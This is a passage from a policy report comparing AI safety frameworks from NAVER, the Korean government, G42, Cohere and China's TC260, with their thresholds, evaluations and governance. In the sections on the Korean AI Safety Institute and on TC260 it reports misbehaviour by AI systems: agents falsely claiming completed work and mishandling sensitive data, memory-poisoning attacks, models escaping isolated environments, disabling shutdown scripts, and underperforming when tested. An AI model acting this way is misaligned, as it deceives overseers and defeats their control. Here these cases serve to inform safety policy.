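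Compute is also a poor guide to a model's strengths, because two models trained with similar amounts can differ greatly depending on their data and the final stages of training. Large 4 is probably well below California's threshold, yet it ranks near the top of a cybersecurity index. Stanciuc reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41% after three more weeks of training.

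Compute thresholds remain useful because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. They work best for deciding which models need a closer look. The AI Act comes closest to this, because it treats 10²⁵ FLOP as a presumption and lets the Commission designate a smaller model. But a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials may not learn that a small model is dangerous until after its release.

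## South Korea: NAVER's framework and the national model programme

South Korea has a company framework, a law on advanced AI and a state programme that pays for national models, but all three leave much the same gap in safety coverage. NAVER, the internet company behind the HyperCLOVA X models, published its framework four weeks after the Seoul summit and has since rewritten it, dropping the severe risks it first covered. The safety duties in the AI Basic Act apply only from a threshold of training computation that no Korean model is known to have reached. The government's competition to choose national models has no separate score for safety.

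### The first version of NAVER's framework

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (17 June 2024) covers loss of control and misuse. NAVER defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as turning a system against its original purpose, for example to develop biochemical weapons.

For the risk of loss of control, NAVER sorts systems by technical level. "Frontier" systems have the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist in the next few years. NAVER aims to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if their performance, roughly measured by training computation, has risen sixfold. "Hyperscale" systems, the level below, have no evaluation cycle, so a large model that is less capable than the leading ones could go without these reviews.

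The sixfold rule would rarely apply. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a sixfold gain takes about ten months, by which time NAVER would have run three quarterly evaluations. The rule matters only if NAVER jumps suddenly to a much larger model. A bigger weakness is that NAVER doesn't specify which results would be alarming or how it would respond to them.

The rules for misuse are firmer. They depend on a system's purpose and on how much it needs safeguards:

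| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release it and monitor it afterwards | Withhold it until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

Heron would belong in the top right cell, so NAVER would have to hold it back until refusal training, filters or other measures had reduced the risk enough. This commits NAVER to delay whatever its rivals do. But NAVER gives no test for "high", so two committees could look at Heron's results and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rule.

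NAVER's board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. This is formally stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the chief executive decides and the board may intervene. In practice, an internal working group has considerable influence at NAVER because it chooses which issues reach the board.

### What NAVER measured on HyperCLOVA X

The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) came out two months before the framework and includes the kind of test the framework would have to draw on. NAVER's red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, gave several models the same hostile prompts and scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). The larger HyperCLOVA X model scored 3.82, while the smaller one and OpenAI's GPT-4 both scored about 4.2. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 for each model. The team also recorded how often attacks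 succeeded and tested the models for toxic language and social bias.

NAVER's framework names three Korean datasets that the company applies to HyperCLOVA X. One of them, *KoSBi* (2023), concerns prejudice against social groups. *KoSBi* tested earlier HyperCLOVA models by having them continue a text and using a classifier to judge whether each continuation was safe. For the largest model, with 82 billion parameters, the share of safe continuations rose from 64.7% to 88.7% as a filter had more candidates to choose from. GPT-3 did better than the HyperCLOVA models on the automatic tests.

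These are useful tests of how a model behaves in Korean, but they don't measure dangerous capabilities. A safety score from 0 to 7 can't distinguish a model that refuses badly but knows little virology from one that refuses well but could help a novice fix a failed experiment, and the two need different protections. NAVER also held a public red-teaming challenge in April 2024 in which cyberattack was one of seven subjects. Participants again tried to provoke unethical answers and did not measure whether a model could break into a computer. Nobody can work out from the published numbers how HyperCLOVA X should be classified for biochemical weapons under NAVER's own rules.

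### Version 2.0: from models to services

NAVER published the current version, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), on 7 July. It now calls the 2024 document a "Beta" but still offers a copy. The copy's cover names the AI Safety Center as manager. NAVER set up that centre only in March 2026, so it has edited at least the cover since 2024.

The new version covers services, such as NAVER's shopping agent, rather than individual models. NAVER gives two reasons. It now builds services from several models, some from other companies, and problems can arise from the combination. The same model can also be harmless in one service and risky in another.

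NAVER sorts possible harms into nine categories, according to who might suffer them (users, other members of society or the businesses around its AI services) and the kind of harm (danger to life and physical safety, economic loss or unjust discrimination). It then checks whether a service operates in a field that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, such as health care. If so, and the possible harm is great, NAVER assesses the service before launch and keeps testing it afterwards. For a general service with a narrow use and little possible harm, NAVER puts basic safeguards in place and mostly responds to problems after launch.

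| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | Loss of control; biochemical weapons | None |
| What NAVER assesses | AI systems, by technical level and purpose | Services, by field, breadth of use and possible harm |
| Fixed schedule | Every three months for frontier systems | None |
| Rule for withholding release | Yes, until safeguards are adequate | None stated; NAVER judges whether a service meets its standards |
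| Weight security | Not covered | Not covered |
| Final decision | Board or its risk committee | Board, through its risk committee |

There is a good case for a framework fitted to local products. NAVER argued in 2024 that culture and geopolitics affect how safe a model is, and the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, Kim Myung-joo, agrees. Kim told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that one model can get different safety results in English and in Korean, so a good score abroad is not enough. Most of the harm that NAVER's tens of millions of users could realistically suffer will also come from services, and a weapons threshold would not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing or a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

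But NAVER could have kept both approaches, since they are compatible. A model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on which service contains it. An assessment of a shopping agent's risks may never include a biology question, even if the agent runs on a model as capable as Heron. Service assessments also don't cover models used outside NAVER's services. NAVER has published the weights of small models called HyperCLOVA X SEED, which people can download and use without any NAVER service. Models of that size probably don't pose a weapons risk, but version 2.0 has no step for checking a larger one.

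Version 2.0 also sets no thresholds for intolerable risk, although NAVER promised in Seoul to set them. NAVER could argue that the promise doesn't apply because it has no frontier model. That may well be true, but the quarterly evaluations in the first version were how NAVER would have found out if that changed.

### How the government chooses national models

The government launched its foundation model project in June 2025 with five teams, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by NAVER Cloud and by the AI arm of the games company NC. The start-up Motif Technologies joined later.

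NAVER was the only one of the original five whose framework appeared in METR's index in December 2025. The government now supports LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. None of the three signed the Seoul commitments or appears in Zhu's collection of frameworks. They may have other safety policies, but they have not made the public promise about severe risks that NAVER made.

In August the ministry of science scored four models: LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open2 and Motif 3. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the results:

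| Part of the score | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User assessment | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The scoring has no separate category for safety. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, and 15 from tests by a government agency, according to the ministry's answers in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Officials praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, so the experts probably gave safety some weight. But the experts' scores, which covered everything from technology to usefulness, separated the best team from the worst by only 2.4 points out of 100, so a team had little to gain in that part of the score from expensive safety work.

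Motif lost its place even though Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry explained that the model did less well on usability. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but in October the same three teams remained. The ministry had refused to publish scores by category, arguing that small differences could harm a company unfairly. That is understandable for a close contest, but it prevents outsiders from learning whether safety made any difference.

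The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world, ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China. That result weakens the assumption that national models lag too far behind to need testing.

The third round is under way, and the government expects to name two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to start a separate frontier AI programme in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, named cybersecurity threats as one reason for it. For that purpose, the government will want models that are good at finding security flaws, and these will come much closer to the thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind set for cyberattack.

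### The AI Basic Act and its compute threshold

The AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to companies whose AI systems took more than a threshold amount of computation to train, which the enforcement decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in California. These companies must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Article 32 itself contains no capability thresholds and does not specify when a company must withhold a model.

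Schwab and colleagues found no South Korean developer above that level, and the national project's next models probably won't reach it either. The government is providing about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, apparently for each team, since the ministry estimates the rent at 40 billion won a team. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the estimate for Mistral, a thousand would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months of continuous work. That is 16% of the Korean threshold, and reaching it at the same rate would take more than three years. LG and SK Telecom can add their own chips, but they would need several times as many as the government is providing to reach the threshold in six months.

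A training run on the same chips would pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four months. If its developer offered it in the EU, a model that the Korean government helped pay for could therefore come under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not Korea's own safety duty.

The frontier programme could change this. At the ministry's rental price, 10²⁶ FLOP of computation would cost about 250 billion won, roughly 5% of the programme's budget. If the government concentrates its money on one or two large models, Article 32 could apply to them from the start. The ministry would then both pay for a model and receive the reports on its risks, which is a good reason to have a separate body test it.

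### What the AI Safety Institute has tested

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a public research institute that answers to the science ministry. Its list of priorities resembles a frontier framework more closely than NAVER's current framework does. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives as examples models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could bypass human oversight. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes the institute testing for dangers in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of AI agents.

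Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models but released only their names and the subjects of the tests, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to show how far the national project's models trailed foreign ones. Kim has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses. This is a large exception, because companies with bad results have the most reason to refuse.

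The main exception to the silence is Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), it scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. The comparison was not demanding, because it was published in the last days of 2025 and both rivals dated from 2024. It also ranks the models against each other without establishing whether any of them is safe enough.

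The institute's tests of agents have been more informative. In a joint test with Singapore, agents that were good at their tasks still looked up or passed on sensitive data when they shouldn't have, and some claimed to have finished work without using the tools it required. In October 2026 the institute reported on attacks against agents built on seven models, none of which withstood the attacks completely. When attackers planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, the agent did what they wanted 91.2% of the time on average, according to Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026). These results support NAVER's decision to assess whole services, since testing the model alone, without memory or tools, would have missed both problems.

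The institute can't require testing before a model's release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found in August that all 42 models had already been on the market and that no Korean model had been evaluated before launch. In November Kim told 김 that the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national project and had helped assess AI systems at Kakao and the National Assembly before they came into use. Both accounts can be true if the institute tested the project's models after their release, or did the work after August.

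Kim said the institute supplies evidence but does not approve or stop releases, which are decided by companies and the government. Kim wants to use diplomacy and new rules to get access to models before launch, because the institute's ability to run tests does not make companies volunteer for them. The institute has also asked the government for a shared test facility cut off from outside networks. The request is sensible given that OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face, and few smaller developers could afford to build such a facility alone.

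Access to foreign models may need diplomacy. But the government could require the two finalists in the national project to give the institute their models before release, and to publish the results, in return for the next allocation of chips.

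## G42 and Cohere: two opposite readings of the same commitment

NAVER dropped severe risks from its framework two years after it signed the Seoul commitments. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, left weapons and loss of control out of its framework from the start. It published the framework on 11 February 2025, five days after G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published one that follows the American pattern.

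G42's framework has all nine elements that METR looks for, and only five others do, all of them American. Cohere's has four (weight security, deployment mitigations, accountability and a procedure for updates), the fewest of the twelve frameworks. Both companies still seem to be on their first version.

### G42's thresholds and levels

G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. METR quotes the framework's two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do much more damage. It crosses the offensive cybersecurity threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

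The first part of G42's biological threshold is a little harder to reach than Anthropic's, because a beginner needs more help than a science graduate. Heron's developer worried about a group with ordinary science degrees, so Heron could cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below G42's.

G42 said in its press release that the framework also had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but its online summary lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible later additions.

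The protections come in four levels, with one scale for misuse of a released model and another for theft of its weights:

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft is highly unlikely, whether by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups |
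| 3 | The safeguards resist sophisticated attempts to get round them | The weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe from concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | The safeguards resist concerted attempts with state support | The weights are safe from concerted attempts with state support |

A model that crosses either of G42's current thresholds appears to require level 2 protections. G42 promises to add a more advanced threshold with stronger protections, such as those of level 3, once a model reaches one of them. G42 would therefore write the next threshold only after a model had reached the last one, whereas the European Code requires developers to always have a tier that their models have not reached.

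G42's security scale has two problems. Taken literally, its level 2 protects against thieves working for a state. For the same dangers, Google DeepMind's current framework recommends only RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. G42 has therefore promised more than a much larger company, perhaps without realizing it. Levels 3 and 4 also have almost the same goal, so a security team couldn't tell from the descriptions what level 4 adds.

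The conditions for halting are clearer. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't reach the necessary level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security. The difference makes sense because a company can limit who uses a hosted model but can't recall stolen weights. But "restrict" is weaker than "withhold" and would allow G42 to sell the model to selected customers.

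### A shortcut for models that trail

G42 doesn't have to run full tests on every model. It first runs public and in-house benchmarks for a dangerous capability. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. If these first tests can't rule out the capability, G42 studies the model in depth.

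Suppose another company has cleared a model that answers 45% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. Heron answers 20% correctly when asked plainly, so G42 would presume it safe and stop there. After elicitation, Heron answers 60% correctly, so G42 would have to go on to the in-depth tests. The shortcut's reliability depends on how much elicitation goes into the first score, but G42 seems to promise elicitation only for the in-depth stage. It should do at least some elicitation earlier.

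G42 also says it may test models built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. That matters because most public benchmarks are in English, and an Arabic model's English score could make it look weaker than it is.

Choosing a comparison model is also difficult. The best current models are unsuitable because OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological weapons and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had met its threshold for known ones. G42 has to find an older or weaker model that another company has cleared using its own threshold and baseline. Still, the rule errs in a sensible direction, because as G42's models improve, fewer cleared models will outscore them and more of G42's models will need the full tests.

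The shortcut works less well for biological design tools, specialised models that propose molecules or organisms rather than answer questions. Benchmarks written for chatbots are of little use in assessing them. G42 acknowledges that there is less research on how to test these tools and commits to developing safeguards for them over time.

### Has G42 used its framework?

A board of four executives oversees the framework. Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer, led the board, and the other members were the general counsel and the heads of technology risk and responsible AI (G42, 2025). Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that hosts G42's safety tests and develops its Jais language models. He would have had a conflict of interest if the board had needed to delay one of Inception's models.

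G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) describes a more complicated structure. A Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee now reviews frontier models, and a separate review committee can halt projects in extreme cases. G42 requires a review by both committees and then sign-off before a system goes live, but it also makes its responsible AI team responsible for approving projects. It isn't clear whose decision would stand if the team and a committee disagreed about a model.

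External review has been slower to arrive. The framework provides for an annual external review of whether its rules are adequate. G42's press release instead described annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", which is more useful because good rules don't help if nobody follows them. Eight months later, G42 still described external audits as something it would do in the future.

There is little public evidence that G42 has applied the thresholds to a model. With the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, but the announcement contained no scores. In the October report's account of the framework, G42 repeats the thresholds without naming a model it has tested against them. The evidence may well exist internally, since G42 has a new repository for its own staff that tracks all the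 models it develops, with their tests and risk assessments.

This is a common problem. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises findings from the International AI Safety Report, notes that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. G42 could do much to solve it for itself by publishing one page per model with the benchmark scores, the outside model it used for comparison and the committee's decision.

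### Cohere's case for judging risk in context

Cohere (2025) starts from its customers. A bank that uses a model to search its own documents knows which employees are using it, can record what they ask and can discipline anyone who abuses it. A public chatbot has none of these controls. Cohere therefore rates each harm by how likely and how severe it would be in business use, and gives four examples:

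| Possible harm | Example of use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Summarising CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation | Asking a writing assistant for stories of abuse | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

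The ratings would be different, Cohere acknowledges, if the same models ran a consumer chatbot.

The approach has advantages. It directs attention to harms that customers are likely to meet, and it treats excessive refusal as a possible harm. For example, a model that refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones puts some applicants at a disadvantage. The three big American frameworks would give a hiring manager little help. Customers can also choose how strict the model should be, so a publisher can allow accounts of historical violence while an employer can forbid all violent content.

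Cohere's protections follow from the same reasoning. Before major releases, outside specialists try to break into the software packages that contain its models. In one exercise, testers reworded the model's safety instructions to see whether it would still follow them, and Cohere turned the results into a test for later versions. Cohere monitors for abuse where it can see how people use its models. When customers run a model on their own computers, Cohere has no access to their data and leaves the monitoring to them.

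Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When it introduced the framework, Cohere (2025) said it focused on practical challenges, not "speculative risks". In the framework, Cohere argues that research on such dangers is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would happen. It says studies of biological weapons look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker would need, and don't systematically compare models with the internet.

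### A launch test that can't detect new dangers

Cohere has what it calls a "bright line" instead of capability thresholds. A model is safe enough to launch if tests find "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. The team that develops the models runs the final evaluation, and the chief scientist makes the decision on behalf of the chief executive.

A rule of this kind can stop a model's safety from getting worse, but it can't detect that a model has become more dangerous. Suppose an old model and its successor both refuse 90 of 100 malicious requests. The old model's ten answers are too poor to help anyone build a weapon, while the new model's are correct. The new model still passes, because its refusal rate hasn't fallen and its knowledge of science has improved, which is the kind of progress the test is meant to approve.

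Cohere promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* likewise recommends clear thresholds for capability or risk, with reasons for choosing them. Cohere's criterion is clear enough, but it measures the change between versions, not the level of risk. Cohere still presents the framework as part of its Seoul commitments. Like NAVER, it could argue that its models aren't frontier AI, but it would need a way to tell when they become so.

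### Does the argument against catastrophic thresholds hold up?

Cohere was partly right about the research. No trial can follow an attacker from the first idea to the release of a weapon, and a model that passes a written biology test may be of little use in a laboratory. The complaint about the internet is easier to answer, because an uplift trial can include a group that has only a search engine, as Heron's did. But weak evidence of a danger is a reason to run better tests rather than to dismiss the danger.

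Cohere's table also undermines its position. Cohere rates the likelihood of child sexual exploitation as low in business use, but includes it because the harm would be extreme. Help with a biological weapon is also unlikely in a bank, and the harm would also be extreme. Cohere therefore needs another reason to treat the two differently, and the only one it offers is that the research is immature.

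That reason has weakened since February 2025. One of Cohere's principles is to focus on risks that are "known, measured, or observable", and cyberattack now meets all three conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could complete tasks usually requiring more than ten years of human experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly sevenfold in the 22 months since Cohere published its framework. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical for cyberattack.

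These results come from the most advanced models, and Cohere would probably reply that its own are well behind. That may be true, but the framework doesn't require Cohere to check. Cohere already tracks malware as a harm, so testing how well each new model finds and exploits software flaws would be a small addition.

The argument from context is also weaker for models with published weights. Cohere advertises Command A+, which it calls its most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source". A person who downloads the weights can use the model without an employer recording their questions or a company policy restricting them. By Cohere's own reasoning, this new setting needs a new assessment, and the low likelihood of malware in an office doesn't carry over to it. Cohere might answer that other open models are just as capable, which would be a reasonable marginal-risk argument if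 it published the comparison.

Its customers have changed too. In June 2025 Cohere (2025) cited the framework in an announcement about supplying allied governments, including defence and intelligence services. In 2026 Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, the strictest level of the American government's security approval for cloud services. The authorisation supports the claim that Cohere's models run in well-controlled settings, but it concerns the security of the service and doesn't establish what a model could help an insider do.

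### Does G42 have the staff for its promises?

By following the American pattern, G42 has committed itself to studying weapons capabilities in depth, protecting model weights from state-sponsored thieves and paying for outside reviews. If G42 can't do these things, its framework gives false reassurance, which may be worse than Cohere's open refusal to make the same promises.

G42 seems to be struggling to keep to its timetable. It planned to set up its governance in the first six months and to expand its safeguards and attack exercises in the next six. Eight months after publication, it was still "actively building" its specialist team, and its top oversight council was only "ready to actively engage". G42 also runs a programme that trains people in Abu Dhabi and Al Ain to label data and attack language models. The programme had 130 annotators at work, 94% of its participants had no previous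 experience of AI, and most of its listed achievements concern Arabic data. These annotators could be very good at finding harmful answers in Gulf dialects that a foreign tester would miss, but G42 would need biologists to run a biological uplift trial.

The shortcut is a good answer for G42 because it lets the company reserve the expensive tests for models that might need them. G42 is also well funded. With Microsoft and a university in Abu Dhabi, it has founded a research institute for responsible AI that it expects to be among the largest in the world. The institute could supply the specialists, and if it is independent of its founders, as G42 says, its results would be more credible than the company's own.

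On balance, G42 has the better framework, because it names in advance two dangers that would require the company to act, and outsiders can ask whether it acted. Cohere's framework probably describes the company's daily work more accurately. Cohere could combine the two approaches by keeping its table and adding G42's shortcut, which is to compare each new model with one already cleared on biology and cyberattack before launch. It could adapt the draft thresholds for both dangers in METR's example framework for developers below the frontier.

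### The Technology Innovation Institute

The other signatory from the United Arab Emirates is the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models. When the UK government announced the commitments, it singled out the institute and China's Zhipu to show how far the commitments reached. The institute was due to publish a framework by February 2025 but had not done so when METR updated its index that December. Zhu's collection of September 2026 contained nothing from it either.

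The institute could argue, as Cohere could, that its models aren't at the frontier. But it publishes the weights of its Falcon models, so any check has to come before release. Its location can't explain why it hasn't published a framework, since G42 works in the same city under the same laws and published its own on time. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in the Emirates for developers to evaluate their models, so the promise made in Seoul is the main public standard for judging the institute. A short document that named a cleared model and compared each new Falcon with it would do much to keep that promise.

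## China: national guidance and open-weight developers

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models in the world. Unlike G42 or Cohere, the leading Chinese developer cannot compare its new model with a better one that is already free to download. The European Code of Practice does not require weight security for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, so a strong Chinese release could also exempt a European company's model from that requirement.

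In China, the government also supplies much of the guidance that companies in the United States write for themselves. It comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee's annual updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to keep its influence over AI. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped draft TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to using AI applications safely that the committee issued for comment in January.

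### What the national framework covers

The main document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in Chinese and English on 14 September. The committee wrote it under the regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It divides the risks of AI into three classes:

| Class | Where the danger comes from | Examples |
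|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | Invented answers, poisoned training data, stolen weights, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Effects on society as a whole | Damage to social structures, the environment and ethics; AI that escapes human control |

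TC260's framework is far broader than an American frontier framework. The committee counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It puts innovation first, but it also calls for prompt action on risks to human survival and for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk.

TC260's concerns about loss of control are close to those of the American companies. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems to improve their test scores. This last example closely resembles the Hugging Face incident,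 although TC260 doesn't name OpenAI. In the preface, the committee adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control where the technology goes.

TC260 identifies three cyberattack risks. People with little skill can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, defences built on fixed rules and known samples may stop working, and an agent with a legitimate task may, without being told to, attack something that obstructs it. TC260 does not say how capable a model must be before these threats become serious. OpenAI's thresholds address similar dangers but specify how many systems a model must break into, how well protected those systems are and how much help the model gets, so a tester can compare a result with them, though imperfectly.

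TC260 has warned about weapons since the first version of its framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes the danger that AI will reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The American thresholds for known weapons address the same concern.

TC260 finds fault with both open and closed models. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust. With an open model, anyone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy after finding a flaw. Version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reprints a state television interview. These prohibitions could restrain a Chinese company that wants to stay on good terms with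 its regulator, but they would do little about an anonymous user in another country.

### Agents

Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the biggest change from the earlier versions is the attention to agents. TC260 gives agents their own risk category and an appendix on managing it, the longest of the three.

An agent that buys office supplies for a company shows how the four risks in that category differ:

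- **Identity and permissions:** an attacker steals the agent's login, or the company has given it access to the payroll as well as the supplies budget.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands "restock the printer room" and orders printers.
- **Tools:** an attacker tampers with the price-comparison service that the agent consults.
- **Memory:** someone plants a false note that a fraudulent supplier is the company's preferred one, and the agent acts on it weeks later.

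South Korea's AI Safety Institute demonstrated the last of these in its October tests. None of the four failures requires a model with dangerous knowledge, so a developer's model could pass every weapons test and the agent built on it could still fail in all four ways. This makes TC260's list useful to small developers, because many more companies will sell purchasing agents than will train a model near a weapons threshold.

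### Risk grades and capability thresholds

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 introduced principles for grading risk in version 2.0 of the framework. In version 3.0, TC260 names three main factors for the grade: the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. Developers and authorities are supposed to match their measures to the grade.

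Suppose a law firm with 200 employees uses Heron to search old contracts, and a lawyer checks every answer. A hospital group uses Heron as an agent that updates the records of two million patients. The hospital's system would get a much higher grade because more people depend on it and a mistake could injure them. But Heron has the same knowledge of biological weapons in both deployments, so a capability threshold would produce the same result for both.

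The two methods are therefore good for different decisions:

| Decision | Risk grade | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How closely to supervise a particular service | Settles it | Helps only with the severe risks |
| Which services a regulator should inspect first | Settles it | Helps little, since one model may run thousands of services |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | Can't settle it, because nobody knows the setting or the number of users in advance | Settles it, if the developer tests without safeguards |
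| How well to protect the weights from theft | Can't settle it, because a thief chooses the new setting | Settles it |
| Whether to pause training | Can't settle it, because the model has no users yet | Settles it, if the developer tests during training |

The level of intelligence is the factor closest to a capability threshold, but a general intelligence grade could fail to reflect a single dangerous skill, such as Heron's.

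A developer could adapt the grades to open weights by assuming the most dangerous setting and the largest number of users, since it can't rule out either. Every open model would then score the maximum on two of the three factors, so its grade would depend only on its abilities. That would make the grade a capability threshold, and China's open-weight companies would still need the same tests that an American framework requires.

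### How much force the guidance has

Version 3.0 is not mandatory, but Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies, and expects companies that adopt it to win more trust from users. It therefore carries more weight with regulators than an American company's own policy would, but less than the European duties, which carry fines.

An official at a research institute that helped to write the framework told 央广网 (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026) that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review them and make spot checks. Companies should also adjust their tests as the technology changes. On paper, this is stronger than a framework that a company writes, applies and judges alone. Wang Zhiwei, an official at another of the drafting bodies, said China still lacks routine professional testing to detect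 contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. The lack of safeguard testing matters most here, because a third party can't verify a company's claim about its safeguards without an accepted way to test them.

Courts may indirectly give the guidance some force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software. A victim must show that the provider was at fault, and the official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers relative to users. Courts could look to TC260's recommendations when deciding what a careful developer would have done. But this liability applies only after an injury that someone can trace to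 a provider, so it offers little protection against a weapon built with a downloaded model.

### What Chinese companies have promised

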